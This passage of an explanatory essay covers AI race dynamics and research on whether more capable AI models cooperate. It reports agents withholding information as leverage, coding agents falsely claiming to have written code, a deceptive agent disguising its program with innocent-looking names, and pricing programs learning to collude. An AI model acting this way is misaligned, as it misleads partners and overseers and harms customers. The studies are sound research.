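Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of such cases could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Another Lawfare article explains that US agencies could reduce this fear without new legislation by announcing that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating such research as automatically illegal. This would be easier to do for joint safety tests than for a limit on speed, which more directly restricts what customers can buy. Congress may not help either. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption.

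### What governments have agreed

President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation. At the end of September, he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it mainly covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures by itself limits how fast a company can develop AI.

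The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Audits and a hotline require a competitor to give up little, whereas the naval and nuclear treaties set numerical limits on what each side could have.

### Could better reasoning end the race?

The company leaders don't seem confused about their situation, since their description of it closely matches the models. But some writers on AI risk think it could help to switch to logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. Under their proposal, each developer would slow down and tell its AI to pursue a compromise between both developers' goals. The winner's superintelligence could work out whether the loser would have done the same, and share the future with the loser only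 if so.

DiGiovanni agrees that the race isn't zero-sum and that conditional commitments could help, but he doubts that following this procedure is each developer's best choice. He imagines two developers, Alice and Bob. If both speed up, neither aligns its AI and both get nothing. If only one speeds up, that developer wins 80 percent of the time. If neither speeds up, each wins half the time. A winner that shares nothing gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

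This makes the race a version of Chicken. If both slow down, each expects 0.5. If Alice speeds up alone, she expects 0.8 and Bob 0.2. If Alice promises to share the future with Bob as long as he also slows down, Bob is still tempted to speed up, because he would expect 0.8 instead of half. Alice would also have to threaten to speed up if Bob did.

DiGiovanni's first objection is that fair cooperation is only one of the efficient outcomes. Alice could expect Bob to settle for 0.2, since that is better than extinction, and try to convince him that she won't back down. If Bob does the same, both are ruined. DiGiovanni also points out that slowing down and sharing are separate acts. Once Alice has won, neither she nor anyone who has taken over from her has an incentive to share, so her stated intention to share isn't credible today.

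AIs could have an advantage on the second point if they could bind their successors in a way that rivals could verify. The first point would still apply, because it concerns which deal to choose, not whether anyone will keep it.

### Checking for hidden progress

Anthropic's offer to pause depended on verification, and the difficulty of verification is a more plausible obstacle to a pause than poor reasoning. Evaluators inside a company can see its unreleased models, but not the work of companies that refuse to admit them or of secret government projects.

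AIs might find it easier to prove what they intend, for example by letting rivals inspect copies of themselves. These inspections wouldn't rule out that someone was training a more powerful successor in another data centre. To enforce a slowdown, AIs would need to monitor each other's computers as well as their minds, so the most important skill may be finding hidden hardware.

Antitrust law is a weaker explanation. It can discourage a deal among American companies, but Congress could change it, and it isn't what prevents a deal between the US and China. If AIs negotiated a slowdown on behalf of competing companies, the companies would presumably face the same legal objection as if their executives had negotiated it. Independent AIs might not have to worry about antitrust law, but they couldn't rely on courts to enforce their agreements.

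### Disagreement about the danger

Some parties may not think they are in a trap. In the simplified moratorium above, a country that puts the risk from racing at 2 percent instead of 15 would break the agreement for any *W* above 0.04. That would be the right choice given its beliefs, and better verification wouldn't change that choice.

Even people who want a slowdown disagree about how long it needs to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

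More intelligent agents should disagree less about the danger, but only if they have the same information. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that arises when rivals invest different amounts in safety research. A party with good reason to think its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to build it first.

Agreement about the danger also wouldn't settle who should lead. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, while Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a greater than 10 percent risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. AIs that faithfully served two such governments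 could still race even if they agreed exactly on the odds of disaster.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This resembles tit for tat, but by pausing first the United States would give up part of its lead, which it might not get back.

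## Do more capable AI models cooperate more?

Researchers can test this by giving AI models a social dilemma or a joint task and seeing whether the more capable ones do better. When all the agents want the same thing, the strongest models of late 2026 coordinate better than weaker ones. When individual and group interests conflict, more capable models have not reliably cooperated more. Results have depended more on the model's developer, the rules of the game and the prompt.

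### Shared lakes and common pots

Early results suggested that more capable models might cooperate more. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues released in 2024, language models decided how much to take from a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. Smaller models kept using it up.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested five newer models in a similar game, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. All five preserved the resource in every run when the players were equal, but most failed when one player had power over the others. Gemini 3.1 Flash was the only model that always preserved it under a "King". Models such as o4-mini reasoned accurately about the game but still ran the resource down early.

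Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that some apparently smarter models cooperated less. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into its group's pot. The multiplier was 1.6, as in the earlier example.

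Every agent also had 20 extra tokens, which members of one group could use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If nobody contributed or punished, each agent ended the round with 40 tokens. If everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, each had 52. The last column shows how much of that 12-token gain the agents achieved.

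| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 67% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | −25% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 12% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 31% |
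| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 29% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | −1% |

The reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, both contributed less than the ordinary ones. People gave 18.3 tokens on average in the experiment that the researchers adapted.

But reasoning itself may not be the cause. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it contributed more but earned less. With high effort, its contributions would have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. The agents actually averaged 37, and only punishment can explain the difference, because a reward just moves a token from one agent to another. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more than high-effort o3-mini but almost never punished, and it earned the most of any model.

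### When helping costs nothing

Free riding in a public goods game can be rational, so low contributions don't necessarily mean that a model is bad at cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the incentive to free ride by letting models help others at no loss to themselves.

In their game, ten copies of a model play 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information that other agents mostly hold. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Whoever sends a piece keeps a copy, and a public directory lists who holds what. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it is finished completes about 204 tasks.

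To tell whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, so a low score should mean that agents weren't sending what others asked for. In another, software answered all the requests, so a low score should mean that agents were asking or submitting badly. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

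| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 completed nearly all the work when software sent the information, but very little when it had to send the information itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, sharing information readily but asking for it badly.

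The agents also wrote private notes before acting. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39 percent of o3's notes, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. If all ten agents wait for a good trade, they send very little information. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody had mentioned bargaining.

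These results don't separate inability from unwillingness as cleanly as they seem to. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. When software made the requests, o3-mini completed only 17 percent of the possible tasks. A model that was simply unwilling to share would not have answered nearly every request in the normal game. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests changed how o3-mini behaved, in which case the middle column doesn't measure willingness alone.

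The study's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less, but the correlation between capability and output was slightly positive, at 0.16. With only eight models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

A small incentive to share raised some models' output a lot. The researchers paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a finished task earned. This nearly tripled o3's output, to about half that of the simple program, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared most of what others asked for, did slightly worse with the payment.

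Instructions that spelled out the steps (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) raised o3's output by 83 percent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. An agent determined to withhold information would presumably have ignored these instructions too, so o3 may have underperformed partly because it did not infer that maximising the group's revenue required sharing information.

Such small changes worked, which is encouraging, but these agents lost nothing by helping. In Alexander's lake example, a bonus would have to exceed the $299 that Steve gains by switching off his filter.

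### Too many agents with the same idea

Agents can also do badly because they think alike. In Hofstadter's telegram puzzle, identical reasoners had to randomise so that they wouldn't all send a telegram. AI systems could face a similar problem if they shared a power supply or radio channel that couldn't serve them all at once.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested this with groups of three or four agents. In each round, every agent either used a resource or stayed away. It gained a point for using the resource when there was enough for everyone who tried, or for staying away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

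When four agents shared a resource with room for two, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8 percent. Agents that decided by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31 percent.

But the prompt told the agents to maximise their own scores, and tossing a coin is a poor way to do that. If the other three toss coins, an agent that uses the resource gains a point half the time, while one that stays away gains a point only one time in eight. Each agent therefore has a reason to use the resource more than half the time. If all four randomise at the same rate and none can gain by changing, each uses it about 65 percent of the time, and overload occurs in about 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models came close to this overload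 rate. The larger models exceeded it, so they did badly even by the standard of agents maximising their own scores.

Mori and Johnson warn that the two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways, such as the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. In games with three agents, all using larger models, and room for one, overload ranged from 25 percent when the prompts described every agent as cautious to 89 percent when they described every agent as optimistic. That gap is much bigger than the one between large and small models.

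Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, cites the result for larger models, but his own experiments test the effect of making a group of agents more sophisticated. He used seven agents built on very small, old language models (versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) that predicted how many agents would try to use the resource next. He then made the group more sophisticated by mixing different models, letting agents learn from their results, and letting them form "tribes" with similar agents.

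Whether this helped depended on the ratio of capacity to population. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest group overloaded it least. When it had room for more than about 60 percent, the most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded it. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

He attributes this to the size of the tribes. Seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three, plus one loner. Three agents acting together fit within a capacity of four but overload a capacity of two. He therefore suggests that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical simple software, while seven cars sharing five chargers should run varied software that learns.

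The ratio is a useful warning about crowding, but Johnson's "sophistication" is not intelligence in the usual sense. Part of the simplest agents' advantage also came from their designer, who had each of them use the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. The other agents didn't know either number. With one place for seven agents, independent agents following that rule would cause overload about 26 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the tribes.

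### Worse together than alone

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies cooperation between agents that have no conflict of interest and no shortage of resources. The benchmark contains 652 programming tasks based on real software projects. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same program, working on separate copies and messaging each other. The researchers then merge the two versions and test both features.

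Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded about 25 percent of the time. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Khatua and colleagues' summary of this experiment doesn't name the model.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped them avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly improve their success. In one failed task, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

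Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why coordination broke down. In 42 percent, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and the rest were mainly failures to share information or answer questions. An agent might say it had added code when it hadn't, and its partner couldn't check because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. So even agents with the same goal faced a version of the commitment problem. Agents that succeeded tended to make specific promises, such as naming the exact lines they would edit.

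A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same difficulty. *Relic* (2026) reports that one agent working alone completed 26 of 47 pairs of features, while two agents working together completed 13. With an added system for organising their work, two agents completed 28. The model could evidently write the code, but two agents needed help to combine their work.

### Where stronger models do better

The clearest evidence that capability helps cooperation comes from Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026). *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* studies games, such as Overcooked, where players share a kitchen, and the cooperative card game Yokai, in which strangers have to work together without agreeing on anything first.

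Each model spent up to two hours writing and improving a program to play these games for it, testing the program only against copies of itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs, so that each played with a partner it had never been tested with. Playing with an unfamiliar partner is difficult because a program can easily come to rely on behavior that only its own copies share.

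In one version of Yokai, where programs played with unfamiliar partners from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs scored 4.3, Claude Opus 5's 5.2, GPT-6 Astra's 6.5 and Claude Fable 5.1's 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over only 25 games. Older and smaller models generally did worse, with some exceptions. In one Overcooked kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs outscored Claude Opus 5's by 202 to 120.

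Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, and the best such pairing was between programs by the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. This gives some support to the idea that very good reasoners converge on the same plan. But the players in these games shared all rewards, so the models never had to decide who should give way or whether to keep a promise.

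In another experiment, Chirra and colleagues told models to write programs that did as well as possible with their own copies, instead of with strangers. More capable models scored higher at this too, but the gap between their programs' scores with copies and with strangers was larger. Greater capability helped the models with whichever task the researchers set, so it might also make an AI better at cooperating only with its own side, if its principal wanted that.

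### The same games, different developers

Where interests conflict, whether newer models cooperate more depends on the developer. In Affonso's social dilemmas, Google's models became more cooperative over time, rising from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, falling from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time.

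Anthropic's models seem to support the optimists, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 percent of the time and the larger Claude models around 70 percent, but the larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit for tat or always defecting, while Haiku also played against other language models. Cooperation depends on the opponent. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5 percent after its opponent had defected, so its overall rate would have been quite different against other opponents.

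Models from the same developer also don't cooperate consistently across experiments. In the simplest game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of Claude agents cooperated 100 percent of the time and groups of Qwen agents never did. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in every round. The two experiments used different games and may have used different versions of Qwen. Cooperation rates also depend on how cooperation is defined. In the first experiment, Claude agents had a perfect cooperation rate but contributed an average of 10 tokens out of 20, while Gemini agents had a slightly lower rate but contributed 12.

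Cooperating more often is not always a sign of skill. In the second experiment, people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing, which gave them less reason to build trust. The Qwen model showed no such difference, and the Phi model cooperated more when its partners changed.

Unconditional cooperation is also easy to exploit. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners through the last round, while GPT-5.2 reliably defected in that round and Gemini 3's choice depended on the circumstances. Someone who knew they were playing Claude could plan to defect at the end.

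### Are the models making mistakes?

Low cooperation counts against the optimistic view only if a better reasoner in the same position would have cooperated, which is often unclear. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers, for example, the standard answer is to defect. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested switched to cooperating once the prompt described the other player as similar enough, so they had defected in response to the game, not because they were unable to cooperate.

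Whether defection is a mistake in a repeated game depends on the opponent. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, backward induction leads to defecting in every round against another perfect reasoner, and GPT-5 Nano nearly always defected. But against tit for tat, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32. A skilled player would notice which kind of opponent it faced, but an average cooperation rate doesn't show whether a model did so.

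It is also unclear what the models were trying to achieve, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal. One model might try to maximise its own tokens while another tries to help the group. Neither would be reasoning badly, and the difference in their contributions would reflect disposition instead of skill. Yadav and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the goal, so their results are better evidence of failure, although they may partly reflect how well models follow instructions.

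Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a workspace for notes. Two of the agents each had half of the information needed for the same answer. The prompt didn't mention the other agents or that the notes were shared. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's notes in all 50 runs. When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents did so in only 1 of 50 runs.

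Across the nine models tested, more expensive ones did not consistently coordinate more often. GPT-6 Astra seemed excellent at finding a partner in one version of the experiment and hopeless in the other. In the shorter version, the agents looked at the store only once, before anyone had written anything useful.

Models' training data includes many discussions of famous games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may repeat a textbook answer without working out what the situation requires. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. New games make this less likely. Chirra and colleagues tested their models for prior knowledge of Overcooked and found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs still beat earlier methods. The models also did well in two kitchens that the researchers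 had designed.

Many of the discouraging results come from older models such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which are far weaker than the systems available in December 2026. None of the studies described here tests a wide range of current models on the game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* or on Yadav and colleagues' game. The results refute the claim that every increase in reasoning ability brings more cooperation, but they leave open whether much larger increases would.

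### What a fair test would measure

The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis is about skill, so a test of it should measure how much of the available gain agents secure, rather than how often they choose an option labelled "cooperate". In the public goods game, for example, Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most, but GPT-4o captured more of the gain. The measure should also subtract whatever the agents destroyed through punishment or conflict.

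The agents would need clear goals that partly conflict. If each represented a different principal, researchers could check whether it found deals that benefited both sides while staying loyal to its own principal. Without the loyalty check, a model that gave everything away would look highly skilled. Some tests should measure how models divide gains, because a model that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma isn't necessarily easy to bargain with. Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates demanded about as much in negotiations as the others.

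Experiments should also test AIs from rival developers together, since those are the AIs that would have to end an arms race. Most of these experiments use copies of one model. Rival AIs would have private information, good reasons to bluff and opportunities to cheat without being noticed. They would also have time to negotiate, investigate each other and write binding agreements. The optimistic case depends on these last three abilities, and an experiment that forbids them leaves it untested. Games in which agents can sign contracts or read each other's code are more realistic, as long as agents can also propose arrangements that the researchers haven't thought of.

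Researchers could isolate the effect of capability by comparing successive versions from the same training run, or one model with different amounts of time to think. A comparison between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 also picks up everything else that OpenAI and Anthropic do differently. Each agent should also attempt the task alone, as in CooperBench, so that researchers don't mistake better programming for better teamwork.

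The same tests should track how well agents deceive partners and escape from agreements. If these skills improve as quickly as the ability to verify promises, more capable agents may be no better at trusting each other. The hypothesis depends on whether the share of the possible gains from cooperation that rivals secure keeps rising as both sides become more capable. Failures by today's models can't refute a claim about "sufficiently advanced" AIs, so its supporters would also have to say in advance how fast they expect that share to rise.

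## Which arrangements make AI agents cooperate?

A selfish agent makes no mistake by defecting in a one-shot dilemma, so changing the rules and seeing whether the agent responds is more informative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, with and without arrangements that should give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. All the models were prompted to maximise their own points.

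Two of the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game with three players. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, both get the lower number, but the player who named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. If both say 5, each gets 5 points, but either could get 6 by switching to 4. The same incentive to undercut each other continues until both say 2. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business while the partner decides whether to share the returns.

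Without any special arrangement, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80 percent of the time.

### Four ways to change the game

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner 0.

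Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the probability of meeting again is at least 50 percent.

Under *reputation*, players change partners every round but can see how each new partner has behaved. A partner who defected last time may have cheated an honest player or punished a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a short record, which lists only the partner's own games, and a long one, which also covers that partner's opponents and their earlier opponents.

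Under *mediation*, players can let a third party move for them. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting independently and 0 by cooperating independently. If Column doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for Row, which is what Row would have done anyway, so delegating is never worse than acting independently.

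Under a *contract*, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a defector has to pay the other player 2. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two players' payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and they played the game with the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every model signed it.

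Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, though their result for the short record is weaker because it relies on threats that a rational player might not carry out. But universal defection is also an equilibrium in every case, so we can't predict from the theorem whether the models will cooperate.

### What the models achieved

The table shows how much of the possible gain each model got, averaged over the four games and all combinations of partners. A model would score 0 if everyone defected and 100 if everyone cooperated.

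| Arrangement | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 14 | −13 | 9 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 50 | 53 |
| Reputation, short record | 32 | 38 | 28 | 20 | 32 | 34 | 40 |
| Reputation, long record | 23 | 27 | 15 | 9 | 28 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediation | 69 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 76 | 24 | 58 |
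| Contract | 80 | 56 | 105 | 114 | 83 | 45 | 78 |

The same models with the same selfish instructions captured 7 percent of the gain under one set of rules and 80 percent under another. When they explained their choices, they mostly cited their own payoffs and what rational opponents would do, so they were not cooperating out of kindness.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. Without any arrangement, the average fell from 7 percent to 2 percent as the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 99 percent because the models that handled these rules badly died out instead.

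The results varied widely between games. Repetition captured 77 percent of the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only 33 percent in the public goods game, where a model has two partners to watch and can't punish one without hurting the other. Contracts captured 88 percent in the public goods game, since they can make only the free rider pay.

### Why contracts did well

A group needs only one model to propose a good contract. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the models' contracts made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. Once such a contract is in force, a model doesn't need to trust its partners or think several rounds ahead, because it only has to compare its payoffs from contributing and from free riding.

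Mediation requires one more step, because a player has to recognize that delegating its move is safe. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was well designed. These failures account for most of the gap between mediation and contracts, and that gap disappeared once weaker models became rare in the simulated population.

But a contract can also move points from one player to another, which explains how the Gemini models scored above 100. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have received if everyone had fully cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Both models' scores varied widely over only three repetitions, so they may not be typical, but they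 show that a contract can increase the total while leaving a player who signed it worse off.

### Why reputation did badly

Reputation depends on agents cooperating in the first round, before anyone has a record. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in that round 50 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also defected often in the first round of the repeated versions of these games, where they would probably meet the same partner again.

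The models didn't recover from a bad start. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, which is reasonable. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The Gemini models, which opened more cooperatively, got the lowest scores under reputation, probably because others took advantage of them.

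The models captured 23 percent of the gain with the long record and 32 percent with the short one, even though the long record should in theory help players tell cheats from those who punish cheats. They also did worse when the game was likely to last longer, which is the opposite of what the theory of repeated games would suggest. With the short record, they captured 54 percent of the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the chance of another round was 70 percent, and 32 percent when it was 90 percent. Long histories may confuse these models, none of which is among the strongest available in December 2026.

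Reputation did work in the Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Models averaged 4.96 points out of 5 with the short record, the highest of any arrangement, and 4.33 with contracts, the lowest. When nobody is tempted to cheat, a record of past behaviour seems to reassure the players enough, and adding a contract gives weaker models something else they can misunderstand.

### Agents that publish their programs

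Contracts and mediators need somebody to enforce them, but agents that can read each other's code need, in principle, only a computer that runs the code as written. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can use this kind of transparency.

The researchers first checked whether models understand strategic code. A model read one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with gibberish.

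Next, pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, wrote programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game for them. Each program received the other's code while it played, and after every match the agents could read their opponent's program and rewrite their own. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

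Agents wrote different programs depending on which of three aims their prompt gave them. Agents told to cooperate mostly wrote defences against exploitation, and sometimes copied an opponent's logic. Agents told to deceive when it was to their advantage tried most often to exploit opponents, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. Agents told simply to maximise their score mixed attempts to exploit opponents with defences against exploitation.

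One deceptive agent planned a program for the Coin Game that would predict its opponent's next move and respond to it. To hide this, it told the programmer to reuse the opponent's functions so that the code looked "harmless and familiar", to add a decoy function that did nothing, and never to mention simulation. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the innocent-looking names. Overall, deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

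The agents used transparency less than the theory of program equilibrium allows. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. Because each match lasted ten rounds, the agents could rely on ordinary reciprocity instead of reading code.

In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, score-maximisers took over the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, even though the agents could read code.

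An experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to the theory. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, whereas Tennenholtz's program requires identical code. Pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over 20 rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt also advised starting cooperatively and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat, so it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from recognising similar code.

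### Strategies in plain English

Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game has no repetition. One player reads another's written strategy, then either splits 60 units equally with them or keeps them all. Each unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so sharing lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Glass entered nine strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each one required against every other. Because the model only judged the strategies, the results show which strategies do well when players can read each other's, but not how models behave.

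A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing came eighth with 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is equally consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. FairBot's designers solved this problem with Löb's theorem. Claude chose sharing, apparently because it judged that the strategy's author would want that. Two other models that Glass used as judges agreed with at least 96 percent of Claude's decisions.

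Conditional cooperators can also end up punishing each other. Players using a strategy called Cooperation coalition take from unconditional sharers, because unconditional sharing helps selfish players survive. Players using another strategy, Chivalry, take from anyone who would exploit an unconditional sharer. Both strategies reward cooperation and punish greed, but players using one treat players using the other as offenders, so they take from each other and lose 40 percent of what mutual sharing would have earned them. As with the two standards of fairness in bargaining, a population does well if it settles on either norm, and the two norms work almost equally well.

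Players benefit from sharing in this game because they value 30 units more than half as much as 60. Two AIs that valued every unit equally, like the AI in Dafoe's coin-toss example, would do no better if both shared than if both took, so they would have no reason to cooperate.

### When sellers cooperate, buyers pay

These games affect only their players, but sellers who cooperate can harm their customers. Suppose two shops buy an item for $1 each, and 100 customers will buy from whichever shop is cheaper, paying up to $2. If both shops charge $2, they split the customers and earn $50 each. If one lowers its price to $1.99, it gets all the customers and earns $99. The shops therefore keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above $1, a trap that benefits their customers.

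Like any players in a repeated game, two shops can keep prices high without speaking to each other. If a shop expects any price cut to start a price war, it compares earning $50 in every round with earning $99 once and almost nothing afterwards. High prices are then stable if the chance of another round is at least about 50 percent.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn to collude without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and to answer a price cut by cutting their own prices and then raising them again over several rounds. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so the danger seemed somewhat remote.

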